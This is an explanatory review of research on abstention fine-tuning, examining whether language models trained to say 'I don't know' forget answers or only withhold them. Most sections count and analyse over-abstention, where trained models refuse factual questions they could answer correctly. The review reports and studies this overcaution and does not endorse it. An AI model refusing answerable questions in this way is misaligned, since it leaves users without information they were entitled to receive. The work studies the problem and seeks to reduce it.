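# Are answers forgotten or only withheld after a language model is trained to say "I don't know"?

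## How models are trained to abstain, and what can happen to an answer they knew

A large language model will answer almost any factual question, and it tends to make up an answer when it hasn't learned the right one. Developers can reduce these errors by training the model further to abstain, or say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Sometimes the model then also abstains on questions it used to answer correctly. For example, a model that replied "Canberra" all ten times it was asked for the capital of Australia might say "I don't know" after the extra training.

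The link between Australia and Canberra may still be in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), even though the model now declines to answer. Or the training may have damaged the link, so that the model gives the same "I don't know" because it no longer knows the answer.

Abstention fine-tuning is further training, supervised or by reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to say "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. The starting model is the model just before that training. Over-abstention is when the trained model abstains on a question that the starting model could answer, as with Canberra.

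### The training recipe

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on written examples of the replies its developers want. To teach abstention this way, developers first have to find out which questions the model gets wrong. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*. They had the model answer each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia with reference answers, ten times, with enough randomness that the replies could differ. A program then checked whether each reply contained the reference answer, a crude method that agrees with human graders about 90 percent of the time.

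If all ten replies were right, the question counted as known, and one of the model's own correct replies became the training target. If any were wrong, the target was a fixed reply that the question was "beyond the scope of my knowledge". The team then fine-tuned the model on about 79,000 of these pairs. The training lowers −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the question and yₜ is the t-th of the target's N words. This makes each word of the target more probable given the question and the words before it.

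That formula contains no term for the fact itself. When the target is a refusal, training raises the probability of the refusal's first word. Because next-word probabilities add up to one, the first word of the right answer must lose probability along with the wrong ones. Training can lower the loss by linking refusal to signs of low confidence, which is what the developers hope for. It can also do so by making the model more likely to refuse every question, or by damaging the association between question and answer. After the training, Llama-2-7b-chat refused 19.24 percent of the test questions even though they carried the label "known".

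The labels have to come from the model being trained, because models differ in which questions they can answer. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from a different model, Baichuan2-7B-chat, it answered 8.85 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 28.57 percent when it was trained on its own labels.

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar method to 8,000 TriviaQA questions and also tested a finer-grained version. In that version, if nine of ten sampled replies to a question were right, the question appeared in the training set ten times, nine times with a correct reply and once with a refusal. The training data therefore partly reflected how often the model got each question right, whereas the simpler method recorded only whether it should answer or refuse.

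In reinforcement learning, the model answers training questions in its own words rather than learning from prepared targets. A scoring rule grades each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat TruthRL as a representative method in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only if the guess is right more than half the time.

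Developers can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. A separate program estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the filter withholds any that fall below a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues call this selective answering. Developers set the coverage, the share of questions that the system attempts, by moving the cut-off. We know that the model still has the answers a filter withholds, because it has just produced them. Abstention fine-tuning instead builds the decision to abstain into the same weights that hold the facts, so there is no guarantee that the model still has an answer it no longer gives.

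### What counts as knowing

Researchers cannot yet look up a fact directly in a model's weights, so they infer what a model knows from its answers when they ask the same question repeatedly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) turned this method into a scale with four grades. The study concerned ordinary fine-tuning on new facts and involved no abstention, but the scale has proved useful beyond that setting. The team asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question ten times, with a different set of worked examples before it each time. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 further answers sampled with some randomness, giving 10 top answers and 160 sampled ones per question.

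A question is HighlyKnown if every top answer is right, and MaybeKnown if only some are. It is WeaklyKnown if no top answer is right but at least one randomly sampled answer is, and Unknown if no answer of either kind is right. For example, PaLM 2-S's top answer for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is right, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital, so the question is MaybeKnown.

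The grades held 24, 23, 17 and 36 percent of the questions, in that order. How much the model knows therefore depends heavily on how strictly one defines knowing. It knows 24 percent of the answers by the strictest definition, 47 percent if the right answer only has to be its top answer sometimes, and 64 percent if a single correct draw is enough.

In abstention fine-tuning, the threshold for counting a question as known affects which questions the model learns to refuse. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly nine times in ten. Cheng and colleagues would have trained it to refuse that question, because their main experiments required ten correct answers out of ten. Yang and colleagues would have trained it to answer, since the simpler of their recipes required only one. Both teams varied the threshold and found that a higher one made the model refuse more often. So when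 a model trained under the stricter rule declines a question it usually got right before, it may be doing what it was trained to do.

A known question is one that the starting model answers correctly in at least a certain share of repeated samples, and any claim that a question is known has to state that share. A never-known question is one that the starting model did not answer correctly in any sample. These questions serve as a control, because training can't hide an answer the model never had. The questions in between make the comparison less clear, and some researchers drop them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown questions for their main experiments on ordinary fine-tuning.

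Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers a question correctly. If it does so 90 percent of the time, it has about a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of being right in all ten samples. A model that is right 10 percent of the time has the same chance of being wrong in all ten. So if researchers select questions that the starting model answered correctly ten times out of ten, then test it again without any further training, some of the answers will already seem to have disappeared. A fair comparison draws new samples from both the starting model and the trained model on the same questions.

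Questions can also be sorted into known and unknown without reference answers. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) does this for its own version of abstention fine-tuning. It takes the model's most probable answer and finds the probability of the least probable word in it. If that probability is above one cut-off, the question counts as known, and if it is below another, the question counts as unknown. This works as a training label, but it measures confidence, so a question the model answers confidently but wrongly also counts as known. That makes it the wrong measure for deciding whether a correct answer has vanished, and the paper uses reference answers to evaluate the result.

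Models can fail to give answers they know even without special abstention training. *BEHONEST*, a benchmark by Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), first establishes what a model knows by repeated sampling, then checks whether its most probable reply is correct. The nine models they tested could generally express what they knew and seldom refused unprompted. Any shortfall on that check exists before abstention fine-tuning starts, so a study has to subtract it when measuring the effect of the fine-tuning.

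### Four things that can change

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's honesty into self-knowledge (recognising what it knows and does not know) and self-expression (successfully putting what it knows into words). A finer division helps with the question of forgetting, because at least four things have to work for a model to answer "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra".

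A model that can abstain relies on four things when asked for the capital of Australia. Its weights must hold the association between Australia and Canberra. The wording of the question must lead to that association, and this can fail even when the fact is stored, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, rephrasing a question is sometimes enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model also needs some internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and some way to turn that estimate into a decision to answer or refuse. Damage to any of the four can make the model say "I don't know".

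An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that how much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on which of its weights change. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, supplying the correct answers to both, so the model was learning new facts and not abstention. They then tested it on other facts it already knew. When training could change all the weights, the model learned 94.6 percent of the new facts, but its accuracy on the old ones ended at 78.0 percent, some 15 points below its peak. When training could change only the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, the model learned the question-and-answer format but almost none of the new facts, and it still got 93.1 percent of the old ones right. Changing only the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge according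 to earlier research, lowered accuracy on the old facts about as much as changing all the weights.

A second run, on known questions alone, left the old facts intact, so the harm came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Abstention fine-tuning teaches no new facts, since the target for every unknown question is the same sentence. This gives some reason to expect that it erases little, but only by analogy, because no model in that experiment was trained to refuse.

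Chen and colleagues trained Llama2-Chat-7B to abstain by changing only its attention weights, so as to leave its knowledge intact. Afterwards, the model correctly answered only 76.1 percent of the TriviaQA questions it had got right before. If facts are stored in the feed-forward layers, whose weights did not change, then the training did not erase the missing answers. It must instead have changed how the model retrieves them, its estimate of whether it knows them, or its decision whether to answer. This conclusion depends on facts being stored in those layers. Even if they are, an answer that the model can't retrieve under any wording of the question is of little use to a user.

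The estimate of reliability can also change separately. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models purely for accuracy, with no reward for abstaining, and found that this often made the models' outward signs of confidence a poorer guide to whether their answers were right. They also tested the models with a probe, a small classifier trained to read out one piece of information from a model's internal activations (the values its layers compute while it processes text). A new probe fitted to the trained model separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so the information was still there.

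Abstention fine-tuning also changes the answers a model gives, not only whether it answers. Across nine combinations of model and question set, Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL corrected more wrong answers than it made right answers wrong. The net gain averaged about 5 percent of the questions that the models still answered. Because this is a net figure, some correct answers may have become wrong.

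Counting replies before and after training therefore cannot show whether a model has forgotten an answer or is withholding it. Yang and colleagues sorted replies into a grid, counting a correct answer that became a refusal as excessive caution. They set aside correct answers that became wrong ones as probable forgetting, which they treated as a separate problem from honesty. This sorting is reasonable for their purpose, but a model that refuses can have lost the fact, and one that answers wrongly can still store the right answer. They also found that once refusing was an option, a model would occasionally apologise for not knowing and give the correct answer in the same reply.

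### Suppressed answers, lost answers and how to tell them apart

A suppressed answer is one that the trained model withholds but can still produce when a test doesn't supply the answer. A model that says yes to "Is it Canberra?" may just be agreeing, and a model choosing among four options will be right a quarter of the time by luck. Answers count as lost if no test that was tried recovers them more often than it recovers answers to questions the model never knew. This comparison is needed because a model pushed to answer will guess, and some guesses will be correct. If a test recovered 60 percent of the known answers that the model now refuses to give and 5 percent of the never-known ones, most of the refused answers were still available. If the figures were 6 and 5 percent, the test would have recovered almost nothing beyond lucky guesses.

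The simplest test is to ask the question again without letting the model abstain (the forced-answer test). This changes only the conditions under which the model answers, not its weights.

In a relearning test, the researcher briefly retrains the model on some of the items and then asks about others that were left out. If the retraining covers only European capitals and the model then names Canberra again, it cannot have learned the name from the retraining data. The fact was still in the model, and the retraining restored either its tendency to answer or its ability to retrieve the fact.

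A model's knowledge can be measured from its activations, without relying on its reply. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inside-Out* with three open models that had not been fine-tuned to abstain. They trained a probe on questions paired with candidate answers to predict from the activations whether a candidate was correct, then applied it to about 1,700 other questions. For each question, they paired every correct candidate with every wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct candidate scored higher. For example, two correct phrasings and six wrong answers make twelve pairs, and if the probe scores the correct answer higher in nine of them, the model's score on that question is 0.75.

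The logit lens is another way to read the activations, and it needs no training. At its last layer, a language model converts its activations into a probability for every word it could say next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of a middle layer. If "Canberra" ranked high halfway through the model and the first word of a refusal overtook it in later layers, that would suggest that the model was in the process of producing the answer when something displaced it.

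Neither kind of reading is the same as the model giving an answer. The probe in *Inside-Out* was given the correct answer as a candidate, so it tested something closer to recognition than recall. Its success alone is not enough to call an answer suppressed under the definition above, because the model might never manage to produce that answer.

The same study shows why a failed recovery never proves that an answer is lost. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 56 percent of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong, so the researchers added the correct one to the candidates by hand. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe then ranked this added answer above every wrong candidate. Some of these cases may be due to luck, especially where there were few different wrong answers. Still, sampling alone would have missed all of them. An answer that seems lost has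 therefore only failed to appear in the tests run so far, and a better prompt or longer retraining can still recover it.

| Test | What the tester does | If the answer appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again (forced-answer test) | Repeats or rewords the question and rules out "I don't know" | The answer was suppressed, provided that never-known questions do clearly worse | The fact may be gone, or this wording may not reach it |
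| Retrain briefly (relearning test) | Trains on some items, then asks about others | The model still held answers that the retraining did not supply | The fact may be gone, or the retraining may have been too short or of the wrong kind |
| Read activations (probe, logit lens) | Looks for the answer inside the model | Information about the answer remains, though the model may be unable to say it | The fact may be gone, or it may sit in a layer or a form that the method misses |

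Whether an answer is suppressed or lost matters in practice because the repairs differ. A suppressed answer may come back with a different prompt or a little retraining on other questions, without anyone supplying the answer. A lost answer has to be taught again as if it were new. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning, and that the more unfamiliar facts a model learned, the more errors it made about things it had known before. Repairing some answers can therefore damage others, although Kaplan and colleagues reduced their 15-point loss to about 2 points by keeping the model's outputs close to those of an earlier version of itself during training.

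A developer who wants information removed faces the opposite risk. If the answer is only suppressed, a model that says "I don't know" may still give it to someone who words the question differently.

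## Before-and-after counts: how many known questions become refusals

The simplest way to see what abstention fine-tuning did to a model is to ask it the same questions before and after training. The starting model answers nearly every question, either correctly or wrongly. The trained model can also abstain, so each question has six possible before-and-after outcomes.

| Starting model | Trained model correct | Trained model wrong | Trained model abstains |
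|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answer kept | Answer broken | Over-abstention: suppressed or lost? |
| Wrong | Answer corrected | Error kept | Error avoided, the aim of the training |

When a question goes from correct to abstained, the counts don't show whether the model forgot the answer or withheld it. A change from correct to wrong is stronger evidence of forgetting, because the model tried to answer and failed. However, the model may have only guessed correctly before training, or the grader may have rejected a correct answer afterward.

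Researchers usually count a question as known if the model answered it correctly before it was trained to say "I don't know". *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines known questions this way and treats all others as unknown. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call it over-refusal when a model refuses a question it could have answered correctly.

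There are two common ways to express the number of correct answers that became abstentions as a percentage. One divides it by the number of originally correct answers, and the other divides it by the total number of abstentions after training. The two percentages can differ widely within a single experiment.

### TruthRL on three models and three question sets

The most detailed recent count comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied abstention training itself. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (queries people had typed into Google) and PopQA, on which all three models did worst. The team trained each model separately on each question set, using 10,000 questions (5,000 for PopQA), and tested it on thousands of others without documents to consult.

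Their main subject was TruthRL, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. They measured risk, which is the error rate among the questions a model still answers. A model can lower its risk simply by answering fewer questions, so they split the risk into parts:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here c is the coverage after training and r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the number of questions still answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the starting model got wrong. The formula is exact. It subtracts the net corrections and the errors that became abstentions from the original errors, then divides by the number of questions still answered.

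For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, r₀ was about 39.8 percent and coverage fell to 72.7 percent. The formula gives a risk of 54.7 − 6.1 − 32.4 = 16.2 percent. We can also use these figures to fill in most of the transition table, shown here per 1,000 questions.

| Starting model | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 564 − b | b | 38 | 602 |
| Wrong | 45 + b | 118 − b | 235 | 398 |
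| Total | 609 | 118 | 273 | 1,000 |

The unknown b is the number of correct answers that became wrong. Zhang and colleagues report only the number of corrected answers minus b, which is 45 here, so b could be anything from 0 to 118. If b were 118, about a fifth of the starting model's correct answers would have become wrong after training. G_ans is positive in all nine settings, so there was no net loss among the questions the models still answered, but many correct answers could still have become wrong.

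The total number of correct answers rose slightly, from 602 to 609, even though 38 correct answers became abstentions. Overall accuracy can therefore rise even when a model abstains too often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what information was missing. The model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions and its accuracy on answerable ones rose together during training. That is good evidence against a large overall loss of accuracy, but some known questions may still have become refusals while other answers improved.

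The next table gives percentages for all nine settings. The "correct before" column and the last column are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' published figures using the formula above.

| Model and questions | Correct before | Coverage after TruthRL | Abstentions that replaced a correct answer | Correct answers that became abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 33 | 51 | 13 | 19 |
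| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 20 | 20 | 8 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 60 | 73 | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 37 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 22 | 20 | 11 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 67 | 78 | 16 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 51 | 77 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 35 | 43 | 13 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 81 | 90 | 29 | 4 |

On average, 84.29 percent of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the starting model had answered wrongly, so about 16 percent replaced a correct answer. The share of correct answers that became abstentions ranged from 4 to 39 percent. On PopQA, only 8 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's abstentions replaced a correct answer, but it abstained so often that a third of its correct answers became abstentions.

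A model that followed its incentives perfectly could still produce the 16 percent figure. Suppose it has a one-in-six chance of being right on each of a group of questions. Under TruthRL, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above one half, so the model should abstain on all of them. About 16 percent of those abstentions will then replace an answer that happened to be correct. The average may still include some questions that the starting model answered reliably, but one answer per question isn't enough to identify them.

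### How the choice of method changes the count

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same models with R-Tuning, a supervised method, and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. Across the nine settings, coverage averaged 43 percent under R-Tuning (ranging from 15 to 74 percent), 56 percent under TruthRL (20 to 90 percent) and 41 percent under UCPO (15 to 74 percent).

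Even without the full transition table, we can calculate a minimum for over-abstention from coverage, the share of questions a model attempts. Qwen2.5-7B originally answered 33 percent of the Natural Questions correctly, but after UCPO it attempted only 15 percent. Even if it had originally answered all of those correctly, it must have abstained on at least 55 percent of the questions it used to get right. Under TruthRL, this minimum was 19 percent for the same model and questions. Both methods started from a model with the same knowledge, so most of the difference comes from the method.

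R-Tuning's abstentions are unusual because they can include the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model learns to give an answer and then add "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and they count "unsure" as an abstention. If the answer before "I am unsure" is correct, the model has not forgotten it. This version also trains the model on the reference answers to questions it got wrong, so it mixes abstention training with teaching new facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, teaching new facts damaged old ones.

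To find out whether learning to abstain improved the answers, the team trained the same models for accuracy alone. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting. The team then used a probe to estimate which of these models' answers were right, and filtered the answers to match TruthRL's coverage. The average risk was 26.0 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for TruthRL. The corrections in TruthRL's table therefore probably come from practice at answering, which abstention training also includes.

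Two features of the experiment affect the disputed cell. The prompt for the starting model asked only for an answer, whereas the prompt for the TruthRL and UCPO models invited them to reply "I don't know" if they were uncertain. Some abstentions may therefore be due to the prompt rather than the training. The second feature is the grader, another language model. In a sample of 100 replies from the starting models, it marked eight wrong that human graders accepted. If the trained model then abstained on such a question, the table would count a withheld answer as an avoided error, which would make the 16 percent too low.

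### Counts on questions the model answered reliably

One correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows something. For questions that the starting model answered reliably, the clearest counts are older.

Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. Llama-2-7b-chat met this standard on 45.05 percent of the TriviaQA test questions. The trained model refused about 43 percent of those known questions, and these refusals made up 19.24 percent of the test set.

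Zhu and colleagues describe the same experiment as a fall in accuracy from 45.05 to 28.57 percent. The first figure counts only questions that the starting model answered correctly every time, while the second includes every correct answer from the trained model, even to questions the starting model sometimes got wrong. The difference therefore understates how many reliably answered questions the model came to refuse.

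The training labels also had a large effect on this count. With the labels borrowed from Baichuan2-7B-chat, the same model refused known questions amounting to 36.37 percent of the test set, or about 81 percent of everything it knew. Those labels marked many questions the model could answer as ones to refuse. A different set of refusal labels seems unlikely to erase nearly twice as many facts, so the extra refusals look more like the model following the labels than forgetting, though the count alone can't confirm this.

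Larger models trained on their own labels refused fewer known questions. The refused known questions made up 17.45 percent of the test set for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 and 10.78 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger models also knew more to begin with, so these refusals fell even more as a share of known questions.

Yang and colleagues defined an over-conservativeness score as the percentage of originally correct answers that became refusals after training. For Llama2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA, their four fine-tuning recipes scored between 9.94 and 15.89 percent. The finer-grained recipe, which used ten copies of each question, scored highest. It scored 24.37 percent on a set of unambiguous Natural Questions that was not used in training.

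They also built a set of 1,000 questions that the model could almost certainly answer. They had the model write simple questions with answers on 22 topics, from animals to finance, and kept only those it then answered correctly. After abstention fine-tuning, it refused between 3.6 and 9.4 percent of them. Training to abstain can therefore make a model decline even very easy questions, although far less often than in Cheng and colleagues' test.

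Yang and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the right answer, even if it also contained an apology for not knowing. Under the recipe with the most refusals, 94 of the replies to these 1,000 questions were refusals and 962 contained the right answer. Those counts add up to 1,056, so at least 56 of the apparent refusals, more than half, also gave the right answer. ChatGPT graded the replies and may have marked some refusals as correct by mistake, but the overlap is a direct sign that the model retained many of these facts.

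### Comparing abstention training with ordinary fine-tuning

Any fine-tuning can disturb a model's answers, so a fair estimate of the effect of learning to abstain needs a comparison model with similar training but no refusals. Yang and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the same 8,000 questions, using the reference answer wherever their simplest abstention recipe used a refusal. This model answered 87.7 percent of the 1,000 easy questions correctly. The models trained to abstain answered between 95.9 and 96.8 percent correctly, counting answers that came with an apology. Ordinary fine-tuning did more visible damage than abstention fine-tuning, perhaps because it trained the model on unfamiliar facts.

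Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison by fine-tuning Llama2-Chat models on TriviaQA. They trained one version on the reference answers and another on data in which "Unknow" replaced the answers to unknown questions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly before fine-tuning that each version still answered correctly.

| Model and training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
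|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reference answers only | 93.9 | 88.6 | 93.5 |
| 7B, with "Unknow" replies | 80.8 | 45.5 | 62.8 |
| 13B, reference answers only | 96.7 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| 13B, with "Unknow" replies | 82.5 | 53.9 | 65.4 |

The measure counts refusals and new wrong answers together, so it merges two cells of the transition table. Comparing the two versions of the model helps to separate them. The version trained on reference answers was not taught to refuse, so its losses of 3 to 11 percent are probably mostly wrong answers. With "Unknow" in the training data, the losses grew to between 18 and 55 percent. Most of the increase is probably due to refusals, which only this second version learned.

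The largest losses were on question sets the models had not seen in training. A model that learned to refuse when TriviaQA questions looked hard might well refuse too often on unfamiliar kinds of question. The Natural Questions figures are also the least certain. The 7B model originally answered only 16.6 percent of the 2,000 test questions in that set correctly, so the 45.5 percent figure is based on about 330 questions.

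### When documents come with the question

Many systems look up documents and give them to the model along with the question. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests abstention in this setting, where the answer may come from the documents, the model's memory or both combined. The systems it tests include Trust-Align 3B and 7B, two models fine-tuned to abstain. Their rate of correct abstention rose to nearly 90 percent, from 35.7 percent for the 3B model and 57.0 percent for the 7B model. But they attempted only 43.6 and 42.7 percent of the answerable questions, respectively.

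The smaller model abstained on 395 answerable questions, and its baseline version had answered 43.2 percent of them correctly. The larger model abstained on 401, and its baseline had answered 52.4 percent of them correctly. Given the overall accuracy figures, about half of the baselines' correct answers became abstentions. The abstentions were also poorly targeted at questions the baselines got wrong. The smaller model's baseline answered 49.1 percent of all answerable questions correctly, not much more than its 43.2 percent on the questions the trained model declined.

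Training also appears to have turned some correct answers into wrong ones. On the questions the smaller trained model still attempted, the baseline was right about 57 percent of the time and the trained model about 52 percent. For the larger model, the figures were about 65 and 57 percent. Correct answers therefore became wrong more often than wrong answers became correct, the opposite of the result for TruthRL. This doesn't establish forgetting, because the trained models may instead have become worse at using the documents. *DeclineCraft* also warns that the comparison measures how the methods carry over to its setting, not how well they do the job they were designed for.

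### How luck creates apparent losses

Lucky answers can distort these counts. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It answers 600 of them correctly 95 percent of the time and the other 400 correctly 25 percent of the time.

If researchers ask each question once, the model will get about 570 of the reliable questions and about 100 of the shaky ones right, so they will mark 670 questions as known. If they then ask those 670 again, the model will fail on about 28 or 29 of the reliable questions and about 75 of the shaky ones. About 15 percent of its "known" answers will seem to have been lost, even though the model was not trained between the two rounds.

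Abstention training turns lucky answers into refusals. If the training works perfectly, the model refuses all 400 shaky questions and none of the reliable ones. Those refusals still include 100 of the 670 questions counted as "known", an apparent over-abstention rate of 15 percent, even though the developers wanted the model to refuse all 100.

A stricter test removes most of this effect. If a question counts as known only when the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten, about 359 of the 600 reliable questions pass (600 × 0.95¹⁰). Practically none of the shaky ones do, because the chance of ten correct answers in a row at 25 percent accuracy is about one in a million. If the researchers ask the 359 questions once more, the model will get about 18 wrong, which matches its real error rate of 5 percent on reliable questions. With perfect abstention training, the stricter test lowers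 the apparent over-abstention rate from 15 percent to almost zero. However, it also excludes the other 241 reliable questions, which the model answers just as reliably.

| Test for "known" | Questions marked known | Fail when asked again, no training | Refused after perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 670 | 15% | 15% |
| Ten correct out of ten | 359 | 5% | Almost 0% |

Zhang and colleagues used one answer per question and always took the model's most probable next word instead of choosing at random, so asking the unchanged model again would nearly always give the same answer. Luck still affects which questions count as known, because the top answer may be only slightly more probable than another, and a small change in the weights or the prompt can then change the answer. Some of the abstentions in their table, and some of the unreported answers that became wrong, must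 have happened this way.

Cheng and colleagues' 43 percent is much harder to explain by luck. A model that has answered a question correctly ten times out of ten will rarely fail on an eleventh try, so their trained model withheld a large share of the answers that the starting model could give reliably.

### The same counts without any change to the weights

Even a count unaffected by luck would not show whether answers were forgotten or only withheld. Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with adding a sentence to the prompt that told Llama2-Chat-13B it could apologise if it didn't know the answer. On TriviaQA, the added sentence turned 12.5 percent of the model's originally correct answers into refusals, while the simplest fine-tuning recipe turned 9.94 percent into refusals. The prompt didn't change the weights, so every fact behind the refusals it caused was still there.

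For the second comparison, Zhang and colleagues withheld the unchanged starting models' least certain answers until coverage matched TruthRL's. They judged certainty by sampling ten more answers to each question and measuring how much the answers disagreed in meaning. On average, 84.64 percent of the answers this filter withheld were wrong, almost the same as the 84.29 percent for TruthRL.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the filter withheld about 36 correct answers per 1,000 questions, and TruthRL replaced 38 with abstentions. The model still had the answers that the filter withheld. It may also still have the 38 that TruthRL replaced, but the table can't show this, because the counts would be the same if TruthRL had erased them.

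## Why training teaches a model to refuse questions it can answer

Training a model to refuse hard questions can make it refuse easy ones too, because the same weights handle both. The model can start refusing easy questions without losing the facts it needs to answer them, so the training signal is itself evidence about whether answers are withheld or forgotten.

### Similar questions with opposite targets

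Zhu and colleagues argued that the two targets in supervised abstention training, an answer and "I don't know", conflict when a model processes questions in similar ways. They call this a static conflict. Suppose a model can name the capital of Australia but not the capital of Kyrgyzstan. It processes the two questions in almost the same way, but training on one raises the probability of an answer and training on the other raises the probability of a refusal. If the model can't distinguish the two questions, it may end up refusing both.

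To measure how common such pairs are, researchers recorded the activations that each question produced in the model's last hidden layer. They compared every question labelled "I don't know" with every question that kept its answer, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. A question counted as conflicting if its closest match scored above a cut-off such as 0.97. They found many conflicting questions across the models and question sets they tried. However, questions that share a prompt format tend to produce similar activations anyway, which weakens this evidence.

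Zhu and colleagues attribute these refusals to sorting training questions by correctness alone. A small change in the activations can make a wrong answer more probable than the right one while hardly changing the model's certainty. For open-ended questions, they measured certainty by sampling ten answers and averaging their similarity in meaning. They proposed training only on the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest.

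### Targets that go out of date

Developers label the questions before training starts, but the model's answers change during training. The model may learn to answer a question it got wrong at the start, while the training target for that question remains "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict.

They looked for it by fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on about 1,000 questions it already answered correctly, then retesting it on the full set. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model had initially given the correct option a probability below one half on 5,175 questions. That probability rose on 69 percent of them, but a rise of any size counted, so far fewer may have become answerable. It rose on only 13 percent of the questions that started at one half or above. The model may partly have become less certain about everything, which would raise low probabilities and lower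 high ones. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the share of correct samples rose on only 12 percent of the questions it had mostly got wrong.

The full method, CRaFT, addresses both conflicts. It drops any unknown question on which the model improved during this trial run, then applies the certainty filter to the rest. The table compares CRaFT with training on correctness labels alone. Each cell gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, then the percentage answered wrongly.

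| Model and questions | Starting model | Correctness labels | Certainty filter only | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 45.2 / 20.5 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 49.1 / 18.0 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 39.7 / 31.0 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 57.5 / 15.3 | 53.3 / 9.6 |

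Models trained with CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than models trained with correctness labels alone in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set that Zhu and colleagues tested, which suggests that CRaFT did not cure over-abstention. CRaFT did reduce errors, and the summary score that Zhu and colleagues introduced gives this a lot of weight. The score is C − W × (C₀/W₀), where C and W are the percentages of questions answered correctly and wrongly after training, and C₀ and W₀ are the percentages before it. For LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, avoiding one error raises the score about as much as two correct answers. CRaFT therefore scored 34.0 there, compared with 20.4 for correctness labels, even though its percentage of correct answers was 10.6 points lower.

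The certainty filter alone recovered about 4 points of correct answers on TriviaQA for each model. But errors also rose, and the share of attempted answers that were correct fell from 69.3 to 68.8 percent for LLaMA2-7B and from 77.5 to 73.2 percent for LLaMA3-8B. The models seem to have started answering more often without getting better at identifying which questions they can answer correctly. Every abstention recipe in the comparison also used training data with four refusals for each answer, which favours refusing regardless of the filter.

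The two conflicts are plausible causes of over-abstention, but these results don't establish how much each contributes. A 2026 reinforcement learning experiment, described below, switched off the training signal from hard questions and provides much better evidence that they make a model refuse easy ones.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

To abstain well, a model would need some internal sign that it is about to be wrong. It might use a measure of its knowledge, such as whether one answer clearly stands out. Or it might learn which types of question it tends to get wrong, and refuse those.

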